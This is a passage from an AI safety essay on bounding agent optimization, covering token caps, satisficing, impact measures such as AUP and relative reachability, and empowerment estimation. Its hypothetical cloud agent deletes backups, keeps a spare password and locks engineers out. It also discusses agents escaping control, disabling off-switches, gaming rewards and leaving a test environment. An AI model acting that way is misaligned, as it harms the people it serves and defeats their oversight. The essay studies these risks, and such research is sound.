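Most importantly, these studies measure how many tokens ahead a model plans, whereas a planning horizon is how far ahead an agent considers the consequences of its actions. A model that internally anticipates only two tokens can still write out a five-year plan, read it back and follow it one command at a time. An agent probably does most of its long-term planning in its written reasoning and saved notes, so a probe of the next eight tokens would miss it.

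That may change if models do more of their planning internally. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) describes a way to train models to work several steps ahead in their internal states before writing the next token. Models trained this way did better on structured puzzles such as Sudoku. The paper suggests adjustable limits on the length of this hidden lookahead to save computing. Such a limit would directly cap lookahead depth, but it would not limit how far ahead consequences matter to the model.

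### Should anyone build long-term planners?

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a policy article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make the most forceful case for treating a long planning horizon as the danger. They argue that capable agents trained to maximize reward have an incentive to deceive people and escape human control when they get the chance, and that the same holds for long-term planning agents in general. They also expect tests to miss this tendency in sufficiently capable agents. They propose that governments forbid developers from building such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

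When an agent discounts future reward, a longer horizon gives it more reason to seek control. Suppose that an agent gives up 50 units of reward in effort and risk to take control of an account, and then gains one extra unit at every step. Control is worth only 10 units if the horizon has an effective length of 10 steps, so the attempt is a net loss, but it is worth 100 units if the effective length is 100 steps, which makes the attempt a net gain. Nearly any long-term goal gives an agent this kind of reason to seek control, because control is useful for so many things.

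Cohen and colleagues' claim about testing is harder to assess. They argue that a test can show what an agent would do with a real chance to escape control only by giving it one, which is dangerous. This seems right for an agent capable enough to tell whether the chance is real. Less capable agents do show in tests what they would do, as the models in the MONA experiments did, but the argument isn't about those agents.

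One objection is that regulators can't see a planning horizon. *Position* (2025), which shares the concern about catastrophic risk, argues that regulators should instead regulate agents by their sequences of autonomous actions. Regulators can observe actions, but a long sequence can be harmless, as the check of 200 machines shows, and an agent may take very few actions before it can take control.

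MONA also suggests that a ban on all agents that act over long periods would be too broad. An agent can carry out a long project because an overseer approves each step, even if its training never rewarded it for gaining control later. It would still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step, and the experiments so far are small. Even so, it makes sense to distinguish agents by what their training rewards, which a regulator could inspect more easily than a model's plans. METR's time horizon can't be used to make this distinction, because a model that completes a 16-hour task may have no goals beyond that task, and one with a much shorter time horizon may have learned to prepare for next year.

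A third difficulty is that a ban on long-term planners would not address short-term harm. This doesn't weaken Cohen and colleagues' argument, which concerns agents that escape human control, but it matters to anyone who wants a single cap. With a planning horizon whose effective length is two months, the cloud agent has little to gain from permanent control of the account, but its objective also gives almost no weight to a disk failure a year away.

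## Why the same budget buys more from a more capable model

Suppose the company caps its cloud agent at 2.5 million tokens per run. Within a year it will probably switch to a newer model, which will get more done with the same budget. The amount of optimization achieved depends on both the budget and the model's capability, so it can still grow with every release if only the budget is capped.

In a note on measuring capability, METR (2026) writes s(x) for the score an agent reaches after spending x, which can be tokens, time or money. Each model has its own s(x) curve. A cap limits x, but the danger of strong optimization depends on s(x).

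### Efficiency and reach

A newer model gains efficiency when it reaches the same score for less. If it needs only one k-th of the tokens on every task, then

s_new(x) = s_old(k · x),

and dividing the cap by k restores the old limit exactly. A newer model gains reach when it attains scores that the older one could not attain on any budget. There is then no number to divide by.

The first cloud model needs 51 drafts to be as likely to delete the backups as the more capable model is with one. This is a gap in efficiency, because the first model sometimes proposes the deletion. But suppose another plan cuts the bill by exploiting a flaw in the provider's billing software that only the more capable model can find. The first model would never propose that plan, even in a million drafts.

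Economists often measure research effort in a single unit, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that, if this were true, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Giving a weak model a larger budget is like hiring more students, so it may not make up for the model's lack of capability.

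*Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes an experiment by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Epoch tested GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in 32 runs. Extra runs solved fewer and fewer new problems, and Epoch concluded that the total solved would level off below 50 percent. Together, all the models Epoch had tried had solved 57 percent across all their runs, so other models could solve problems that more runs of GPT-5 probably never would.

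### Three generations of models on the same tasks

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) measured efficiency and reach separately. The researchers, most of them at AISI, tested three successive Claude Opus models and three successive GPT-5 models, released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six had the same agent software and the same budgets, which ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt depending on the benchmark. Each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit more than one answer per attempt. In half of the attempts, it learned after each submission whether the answer was right. For a further benchmark of hacking tasks, the researchers used AISI's existing results from ten models, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

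The study counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two attempts solved it, so one lucky success was not enough. For those tasks, it measured how many output tokens a solution took and what share of attempts succeeded.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Do newer models solve more tasks? | Do they use fewer tokens per solution? | Do they succeed more consistently? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (Cyber CTFs) | 71 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
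| Command line (TerminalBench) | 86 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mathematics (FrontierMath) | 12 | Yes | No clear change | Yes |
| Expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam) | 100 | Yes | No clear change | Yes |
| Medicine (HealthBench) | 100 | Yes | Yes | No clear change |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, but token use fell on only four. The effect of model generation on reach was about 18 times as large on FrontierMath as on SWE-Bench Pro, although the FrontierMath figure is based on 12 public problems that newer models may have seen in training.

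Newer models solve harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens, so comparing tokens per solution might hide gains in efficiency. McFadyen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only tasks that every model had solved, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the models solved more and more of the problems, but a company that tracked only tokens per solution would have seen no clear reason to change its cap. The study used one simple agent design, and better designs might give different results. Still, the results make it hard to assume that progress steadily reduces the tokens needed per solution.

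### Seven months under one cap

AISI has also run its hacking tests with a constant cap of 2.5 million tokens per task (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). It keeps the cap low to compare models over time. It estimates each model's 80 percent time horizon, as METR does, but for hacking tasks.

Under this cap, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, managed tasks that take an expert about 16 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, completed all six of the longest tasks, which take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. A company that chose 2.5 million tokens to limit its agent to about 15 minutes of expert hacking would have been allowing a full day's work seven months later. Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI relied on experts' estimates for many of the human times, but errors from these sources are unlikely to explain a thirtyfold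 increase.

Longer attacks still need larger budgets. One AISI test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on an undefended corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A 2.5-million-token cap would therefore have prevented every model tested from completing it, at least in a single run.

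McFadyen and colleagues reanalyzed results from runs with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress on this test early, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview got much further before leveling off. This was the second version of Mythos Preview that AISI had tested, and it did better than the first. It completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete AISI's other simulated network attack. AISI points out that capability can jump between versions of the same model. A company that tests its cap only when the model's name changes could miss such a jump.

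### The falling cost of an equal result

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that each solved about 27 percent of FrontierMath. OpenAI's o4-mini, at high effort in April 2025, used about 43 million output tokens. GPT-5.2, at low effort in December 2025, used about 5 million, but it still cost about a third as much because its tokens were more expensive. To hold GPT-5.2 to o4-mini's score, a company would have had to cut a token cap by almost 90 percent, but a spending cap by only about two thirds.

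McFadyen and colleagues found no clear drop in tokens per solution on FrontierMath, which seems to conflict with this, but they ran every model at high effort, while Epoch compared high effort with low. Epoch's totals presumably also include tokens spent on problems the models failed to solve, so a model that stops sooner on problems it can't solve would look more efficient.

Estimates of the general trend differ widely. Epoch estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. Tadepalli relies mainly on a study that used the prices of openly available models to estimate how much less computing they need each year to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) calculated how fast the cost of running a broad set of tests falls for models above a fixed score, in *Inference Scaling and the Future of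 Training Compute Thresholds*.

| Source | Fall in cost or computing per year | A $10 cap after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 5 to 10 times | $1 to $2 |
| Tadepalli | 3.2 times (range 1.5 to 6.8), excluding better hardware | $3.11 (range $1.48 to $6.49) |
| Ruiloba Portilla | 73 times (median) | $0.14 |

The third column shows what would happen if the company tightened a $10 spending cap in line with each estimate. The estimates also depend on the method of averaging. Ruiloba Portilla's weighted average is about 32,000 times a year, but only 27 times without the score level that includes o1, an unusually expensive early reasoning model. Epoch warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on these tests.

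### Bigger jobs and harder searches

Newer agents may also spend more than older ones, because people give them bigger jobs. Epoch AI credits Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with the point that an agent's cost should be compared with the cost of paying a person to do the same task.

Suppose this year's agent spends $5 on a job that would cost $100 if a person did it, and next year's agent spends $50 on a job that would cost $1,000. Spending and the size of the job have both risen tenfold, so the agent still costs 5 percent as much as a person. If next year's agent had spent $50 on the $100 job, its relative cost would have risen to 50 percent. This would be inference scaling in the strict sense, meaning more computing for the same work. A $20 cap would stop both $50 runs, although only the run on the small job involves an unusually intense search.

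The company could instead set the budget in proportion to how long the job would take a skilled person. AISI found some support for this in 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. Tasks that would take a person longer needed more tokens, even in the successful run that used the fewest. AISI describes the relationship as roughly proportional or weaker, but token use rises faster than that in its examples, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. A budget based on human time would therefore be approximate.

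A budget proportional to the size of the job would give an agent less room to search for clever tricks on a small job. But the company would have to guess how many hours of work "cut the monthly bill" represents, because the task has no set length. Deleting the backups takes so little work that it would fit within almost any budget the company chose.

### Where the extra achievement comes from

A more capable model gets more from the same budget partly because training is itself a search. The finished model can produce in a few tokens what took many attempts to find during training, and a cap on a run doesn't count those attempts.

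Yudkowsky proposes measuring intelligence as achievement divided by resources, so the result depends on whether the resources include training. In *Optimization*, he calls evolution stupid by human standards because engineers achieve comparable things with far less time and material. By the same standard, an agent that finds a brilliant plan in 500 tokens is very intelligent if we count only those tokens, but much less so if we also count its training. A commenter on the post adds that if we ignore resources, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search.

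Epoch AI estimated that the training that produced the first reasoning models improved performance on some benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch attributed the gain about equally to the new training and to longer thinking. But this split is uncertain, because the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking switched off.

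OpenAI released two openly available models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on the same day, which makes them useful to compare. The larger model was trained with about nine times as much compute. Ruiloba Portilla found that it scored higher for any given number of tokens. It also gained about five times as much per additional token on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, although the smaller model gained more per additional token on another test.

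Better models also make better first attempts. On TerminalBench and Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models tended to gain less from submitting again, probably because they were more often right the first time. Newer models also gained less when the researchers split one budget among ten attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A cap on the number of attempts would therefore limit the newest models less than older ones.

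Small improvements in reliability compound over a long task. Suppose a scheme has 40 steps, all of which must go right, and the agent learns only at the end whether it worked. A model that gets each step right half the time needs about a trillion attempts on average, while one that gets each step right nine times in ten needs about 68. The better model is less than twice as reliable at each step, but it can complete a scheme that is in practice out of the other's reach. If both models can check each step and retry it before continuing, they need about 80 and 44 tries at single steps, so the same improvement looks like a modest gain in efficiency.

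Newer models make better use of long runs. On FrontierMath, scores for Opus 4 and GPT-5 leveled off early, while those for later models generally kept improving as their budgets grew. In an Epoch test where models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

A tight token cap takes away much of a more capable model's advantage. AISI found that, across models released over the past year, the length of hacking task they could complete rose about 60 percent more steeply with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. For one recent model, the larger budget raised that length from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. A fixed cap therefore slows the growth in what agents achieve, but doesn't stop it.

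### Keeping a cap up to date

The simplest policy is to tighten the cap by a fixed factor with each generation of models. This would work well if efficiency improved equally on every task, because under the smaller budget the new model could do as much useful work as the old one and no more harm.

But the number of tokens needed may fall faster for dangerous tasks than for useful ones. Suppose an old model needs 2 million tokens for a useful job and 10 million for a damaging attack. A cap of 5 million allows the job and blocks the attack. If a new model needs 1.5 million for the job and 1 million for the attack, any cap that allows the job also allows the attack. In AISI's results, newer models also do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the set, and a tighter cap would make them do even worse on those tasks.

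A better policy is to base the cap on measured performance. The company would choose tasks its agent should not be able to complete and test each new model on safe copies of them at several budgets. It would then set the cap below the smallest budget at which the model succeeds too often. These tests are much cheaper to run than AISI's because they can stop at the largest budget the company would allow. However, showing with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 runs without a success.

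METR notes that an agent may work differently depending on how long it expects to have. An agent that expects 50 million tokens might spend the first 2 million exploring, so stopping it there would underestimate what it could do if it knew from the start that it had only 2 million. The company should therefore tell the agent its real budget during the tests.

The company also needs a safety margin, because users may find better ways to run the model than the testers did. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiments, allowing models to submit more than one answer raised scores by 6 to 17 percentage points. No margin is large enough for the more capable cloud model, because even its first draft proposes the deletion 1 time in 20.

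A company could express the limit in human terms instead, for example by allowing no run to achieve more than a skilled person could in four hours. In METR's notation, with s_H for the person's score and s_A for the agent's, the agent's budget would be

x = s_A⁻¹(s_H(4 hours)).

The limit stays the same across models, while the budget shrinks as models improve. This gives the limit a more consistent meaning than a token count has. However, it requires data on how people's results improve with time, and it would allow an agent to delete the backups, because an administrator could do that in a minute.

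### A better model might propose fewer harmful plans

The rates for the two cloud models are invented, and a more capable model might instead propose deleting backups less often because it understands what they are for. AISI's studies don't show which is true, because they count solved tasks rather than harmful proposals.

If a better model proposed the deletion only once in 10,000 drafts, the company could let it compare 100 drafts and stay within a 1 percent risk, while the first model could compare only ten. Automatically tightening the cap for the better model would then waste its abilities without making anyone safer.

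There are reasons not to count on this. In all four pairs of models that researchers compared, gaming increased after reasoning training, which accounts for much of the recent progress. A more capable model can also propose harmful plans that an older model could not. It is also more likely to succeed at the harmful plans it attempts. If it attempts half as many but its success rate rises from 10 to 80 percent, it does four times as much harm.

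The objection is therefore a good reason to measure each model rather than assume that every new one is more dangerous. The company would have to count harmful proposals as well as successful attacks, and look for kinds of harm that the old model could not cause.

### Limits on training compute

Limits on training compute become outdated in a similar way. Ruiloba Portilla examines an international agreement, proposed by MIRI's governance team, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and oversight for runs above 10²².

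Better training methods weaken such thresholds. Tadepalli cites an estimate, based on language models from 2012 to 2023, that the training compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months. At that rate, MIRI's upper threshold would have to fall to about 1.4 × 10²³ within two years to keep the same performance out of reach. Given the estimate's error range, the necessary cut could be anywhere from 3-fold to 40-fold. A single invention can also have a sudden effect. Early reasoning models made a roughly tenfold gain on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI thinks they probably used less than 20 percent more training compute.

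Developers can also make up for less training with more reasoning at run time. To reach 70 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed about 111,000 tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but a ratio of about 14 is closer to 1.2. More reasoning helps only up to a point, because the gains from extra tokens leveled off for models from every period he examined. He concludes that training thresholds are still useful.

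A training threshold and a run-time cap could therefore support each other. The threshold would limit how capable a company's model can be at a fixed token budget, and the cap would limit how far extra tokens can make up for less training. A company could lower its own cap the day after a bad test result, while changing the threshold would require governments to renegotiate a treaty.

Both could fail if developers use long runs to create training data. A developer can let a model reason at great length, keep the best results, and train another model of the same size to produce them directly. Ruiloba Portilla finds no direct evidence of how far developers have taken this, but the falling cost of running models makes it easier. A cap on the company's cloud agent would not cover that reasoning, because it would already have happened at the developer's data center.

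## Limits on how extreme the outcome may be

A cap on tokens has to shrink whenever a better model arrives, because that model can do more with the same tokens. A limit on the outcome avoids this problem. If a company forbids its cloud agent to cut the monthly bill by more than $2,000, the limit is the same for every model, however long the agent reasons and however many plans it compares. It also restricts the outcome, which is what can harm the company, rather than the reasoning, which harms nobody. Deleting the company's backups does the same damage whether the agent thought of it in its first draft or its thousandth.

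A result can be extreme in its score, in its effect on the world, or in what it lets the agent do next. Deleting the backups has an extreme score because it saves $3,000, while ordinary plans save $0 to $2,000. It also has an extreme effect because the company can no longer recover from a disk failure. Keeping a spare administrator password saves no money and does no damage by itself, but it lets the agent do far more in the account than its task requires.

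### A ceiling on the score

Suppose about $2,000 of the monthly bill is waste, such as idle machines and oversized servers. Up to that amount, a larger saving usually means a better plan. Beyond it, the agent can save more only by removing something the company uses. This is extremal Goodhart, in which the relation between the proxy and the goal changes once the score leaves its ordinary range.

*Embedded Agency* contrasts this with regressional Goodhart, which occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. A statistician can correct for that by expecting somewhat less than the score predicts. The difference is like that between interpolation and extrapolation. The company can learn a lot about a saving of $1,000 from data on savings of $500 and $1,500, but little about a saving of $3,000. A ceiling keeps the agent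 within the range the company has experience with.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes two other forms of Goodhart's law. A ceiling does little about either, because both can produce savings that look ordinary. In causal Goodhart, changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. For example, the agent could postpone $800 of charges until next month, which lowers this invoice but not the company's total cost. In adversarial Goodhart, someone else games the proxy. A supplier who learns that the agent looks only at the next invoice could charge little for the first month and raise the price later.

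### Satisficing and capped goals

A satisficing agent looks for a plan that is good enough. For example, it might draft plans one at a time and carry out the first that saves at least a target amount. The chance that it deletes the backups then depends on the target.

| Target saving | First model | More capable model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 5% |
| $1,500 | 0.4% | 17% |
| $1,900 | 2% | 51% |
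| $2,500 | 100% | 100% |

A modest target keeps the first model fairly safe. As the target rises, fewer ordinary plans meet it, so the deletion makes up a larger share of the acceptable plans, much as it does with a quantilizer. At $2,500 only the deletion qualifies, so a model looking for a "good enough" plan has to choose it. Adding a ceiling of $2,000 would rule out the deletion in every row, but in the last row it would leave no acceptable plan.

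A capped goal works differently. The agent still maximizes, but its score stops rising at the target t, so it maximizes the expected value of

min(saving, t).

Capping the score at a target of $1,500 removes any reason for the agent to save $3,000. It doesn't limit the means, however, because the capped score still favors plans that are more likely to reach the target. Suppose that switching off idle machines has a 98 percent chance of saving $1,500 and otherwise saves nothing, because engineers switch the machines back on. If the agent also locks the engineers out, the chance rises to 99.9 percent. The expected capped score rises from $1,470 to $1,498.50, so an agent that maximizes this score will lock the engineers out to gain $28.50.

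In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) recounts a more dramatic version by Marvin Minsky. An AI whose goal is to prove a mathematical conjecture turns the whole Earth into computing resources to maximize its chance of success. The goal is very limited, since a proof either exists or doesn't, but there is always another way to raise that chance.

One response is to set the target as a probability below 1. If the company asks for a 95 percent chance of saving $1,500, switching off the machines is enough, and the agent doesn't need to lock anyone out. It may still do so, because locking people out also meets the target, and how often it does depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans. Turner also argues that the tendency to seek power extends to many decision procedures besides maximizing, so replacing the maximizer doesn't by itself remove the danger.

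### Agents that aim for a range

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) designed an agent that doesn't maximize its main objective. Its user specifies an aspiration, which is a set of acceptable results on one or more measures. In one of their examples, the aspiration is to buy ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples, for at most €1 each, and buying more than ten would not be better.

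The agent needs a complete model of its environment, including the probability of every consequence of every action. At each step it picks one action freely, then picks others that would move the expected result in different directions. It chooses among all of these actions at random, with probabilities that keep the expected result inside the aspiration and favor the freely chosen action as much as possible. After seeing what happens, it calculates a new aspiration for the remaining steps. Dima and colleagues prove that if the original aspiration is achievable, the agent fulfills it on average.

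Many actions are compatible with an aspiration, so the designer can choose among them for safety. The agent could prefer actions with predictable results, or actions close to what people usually do. It could also avoid situations in which it could throw its surroundings into disorder if it malfunctioned. Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing any such criterion completely, since that would bring back extreme optimization. They use the criteria to make some actions more likely than others and leave the rest to chance, because they think a random acceptable action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. They do not test whether the criteria make agents safer.

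An aspiration to save between $1,500 and $2,000 on average does not rule out deleting the backups, which saves $3,000. An agent that deletes them half the time and does nothing otherwise saves $1,500 on average, which fulfills the aspiration. To exclude the deletion, a company would need the range to apply to every run.

Even then, the agent could delete the backups and rent a useless server for $1,000, so that the net saving is exactly $2,000. An aspiration-based agent has no particular reason to do this, since it isn't trying to save as much as possible. Still, the user can't infer much about the agent's methods from a net saving inside the range. The method allows the user to add a second measure, such as a limit on the probability that the backups disappear, but someone would have to think of the backups first.

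### Measuring the effect on the world

Impact measures are meant to limit side effects without anyone having to list them. The two best-known versions compare what is possible after an action with what would have been possible without it.

Relative reachability, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, asks how many situations an agent has put out of reach. Let s be the state after the agent acts and b the baseline state, meaning the state to compare it with. Let R(s; x) be how easily the agent could get from s to another state x, from 0 for impossible to 1 for certain. The penalty is the average loss over all N possible states:

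d(s; b) = (1/N) · Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Suppose that, in a small version of the cloud account, an idle machine is either on or off and the backups either exist or don't, which gives four states. Before the agent acts, it can reach all four. If it switches off the machine, it can still reach all four, because it can switch the machine back on, so the penalty is 0. If it deletes the backups, it can no longer reach the two states with backups, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. Deletion is therefore the worst plan by this measure, even though it is the best plan judged by the invoice. This example ignores the time it takes to reach a state, which the full measure can include.

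Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compares goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals in addition to its task. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

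Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent maximizes

task reward − λ · penalty / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The division turns the penalty into a fraction of what the agent could otherwise achieve, and λ sets how much the fraction counts.

Relative reachability and AUP can differ in how much the penalty grows with the size of a loss. Suppose the company has four backups. Deleting one puts half of all combinations of intact and deleted backups out of reach, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 1/2. Deleting all four gives 15/16, which is less than twice the penalty for deleting one. AUP with one auxiliary goal for each backup gives penalties of about 1/4 and 1, which fit the damage better. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving important states more weight, which could narrow this difference.

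Turner and colleagues tested both measures in five gridworlds, small computer environments in which an agent moves from square to square. Each test has a tempting side effect that doesn't lower the agent's task reward.

| Test | Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
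| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The auxiliary goals were random and unrelated to crates or vases. The standard setup used 30 of them, but as few as five produced careful behavior. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that actions which damage one goal tend to damage many others. This is encouraging because a designer may not need to know what people value to protect it. But the description of a gridworld contains everything that matters in it. If random goals were defined only on an invoice, damage to backups would not affect them.

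A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty. A designer who wants a true cap can instead reject every action whose penalty exceeds some limit. Krakovna and colleagues object to such constraints with the example of an agent that has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs irreversibly. If the penalty is subtracted from the reward instead, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs but not the penalty for breaking a vase. This requires the right penalty weight, λ. In Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent with λ above 1 never reached the goal that would finish its task, because reaching it would have ended the episode and made every auxiliary goal unattainable.

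Krakovna and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty and kept the one with the best hidden performance score, which included safety. A company that could calculate such a score for its cloud account would have little need for an impact measure.

### Compared with what?

Relative reachability failed the off-switch test because it counts only losses, and it failed the vase test because of its baseline. The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' environments, a dish of sushi moves along a belt towards a hungry customer. An agent that tries to preserve the starting state takes the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. This agent scored 0 on a scale where 1 is ideal, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. On the cloud account, an agent with this baseline might undo changes that engineers made overnight.

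Another choice of baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. This removes the reason to interfere, but it rewards the agent for undoing its own good work. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt takes the vase off, collects the reward, and puts it back to break, because the vase would have broken anyway. The cloud agent could switch off idle machines until the invoice arrives and then switch them on again.

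Turner and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. When Krakovna and colleagues adopted a version of this stepwise baseline, relative reachability avoided both interference and offsetting in their tests. So for these two problems, the choice of baseline seems to matter more than the choice between the two measures.

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent disables an off-switch one step before it would have shut the agent down, comparing only the next step gives a penalty of 1, because the agent is still running either way. Comparing the whole future gives a penalty of 250 at the discount factor Turner and colleagues used. Simulating what happens if the agent then does nothing for a while fixes this. The AUP agent that passed all five tests did so using this simulation and a perfect model of its environment. A version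 that learned without a model failed the off-switch test.

Doing nothing is never penalized under this baseline, even when it causes harm. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent driving on a winding road isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the car would crash if the agent stopped steering. An agent in charge of the cloud account could likewise ignore a warning that a disk is about to fail without being penalized. AUP might even penalize it for copying the data to safety, because the penalty covers every change in what the agent can achieve, including improvements.

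Turner and colleagues penalize improvements because an agent that escapes shutdown can achieve more than one that accepts it, so a measure that counts only losses gives it no reason to leave the off-switch alone. But the stepwise baseline handles the spare password badly. The agent already has the password, so it can keep it by doing nothing and incurs no penalty. AUP would penalize giving the password up, because that would reduce what the agent can do.

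Turner's thesis reports that AUP also works in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, with little loss in task performance. Experiments with language models are at an early stage. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four models in text versions of older gridworlds, without an impact penalty. In the gridworld where a box can get stuck, all four scored 6 to 10 points lower on the hidden safety measure than on the reward they could observe; the maximum was about 45. The problem therefore also occurs in language-model agents, at least when their instructions don't mention side effects.

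No real computer system can calculate the best possible result for every auxiliary goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces these calculations with scores from weaker models and raises the penalty after each observed failure. This method suits frequent, visible failures better than a rare disaster that nobody notices for months.

### The agent's own options

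The password case requires a measure of what the agent is able to do. The usual candidate is empowerment, which measures, in bits, how much an observer can learn about what happens next from knowing the agent's actions. If an agent has two equally likely actions that lead to different futures, it has 1 bit of empowerment. With four such actions, it has 2 bits. If every action leads to the same future, it has 0 bits.

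Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a way to estimate this from text. They use what an agent actually does, so their measure is the average, over the agent's own runs, of

log₂ [ P(future state | current state, action) / P(future state | current state) ].

Simple counting fails with text because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" would count as different states. The EELMA method therefore uses a language model to turn each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that texts with the same meaning end up close together. It then trains two predictors of later observations, one given only the current observation and the other also given the action. The difference between their scores indicates how much the action mattered.

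Song and colleagues first tested the method on text versions of a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate empowerment directly. The method's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the directly calculated values. Agents had very little empowerment when immovable boxes shut them in, more when there was a way out, and most when they could push the boxes. Removing the instruction to reason before acting cut empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle.

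They then tested older models such as GPT-4o and o3 on WebArena, a set of realistic websites. In three of its four areas, models with more empowerment also earned more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94, but in the fourth, an online shop, they found no relation. On airline tasks from a customer-service test, empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74. On retail tasks the order reversed, because the smaller models invented invalid tool calls and received many different error messages, which the method wrongly counted as influence.

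In the experiment closest to the spare password example, the agent had to find login details on a hidden page and enter them. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, so the negative value is an error of the method.) The method was not given a definition of a password. This is the most promising result here for a limit on options, though a difference between averages doesn't show that a threshold would catch individual logins. The agent also needed to log in to complete its task, so a cap that blocked the login would have prevented it from doing so.

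Song and colleagues report that the Qwen model had surprisingly high empowerment on a copy of Reddit, although it did badly on the tasks. In 40 percent of its runs, it left the test environment for outside websites such as the real Reddit. They say this artificially inflated the estimate, which is fair if the estimate is meant to measure ability. But a high estimate would be a useful warning for a company that wants to know when its agent leaves the systems it is supposed to stay in.

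Empowerment gives odd results for the deletion of the backups. If no other action leads to an account without backups, the deletion scores the same as it does in bits of optimization, about 10 for the first model and only 4.3 for the more dangerous one. It adds only about 0.01 bits to the average over everything the first model might do. The deletion also leaves the agent with fewer options, so a limit on gains in options would not prevent it.

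Empowerment can also stay the same when an agent replaces one reachable state with another, as Krakovna and colleagues point out. The measure could therefore miss an agent trading access to a test server for access to the payroll. Song and colleagues add that empowerment leaves out indirect influence over other people's beliefs and decisions, such as persuading staff to drop their approval checks.

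### A cure, a cheaper storage plan and an expiry date

Suppose a medical agent uses a simulation to search for a drug. Ordinary candidates help 5 percent of patients, and the agent finds one predicted to cure 90 percent. A ceiling on the score would reject this candidate even if it were a real cure. But a fault in the simulation could produce a similar score. If 1 candidate in 10,000 is a real cure and 1 in 1,000 gets a similar score by mistake, ten out of eleven such results are false. The drug should be tested, so a ceiling works better as a trigger for review than as a reason for rejection, provided the agent only proposes the drug and people decide whether to use it.

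A limit on effects could also rule out the cure, because eradicating a disease is a very large and partly irreversible change, and a measure of size doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. But an agent under a strict limit on its options could still find the cure, since designing a molecule requires no new passwords or control over a laboratory.

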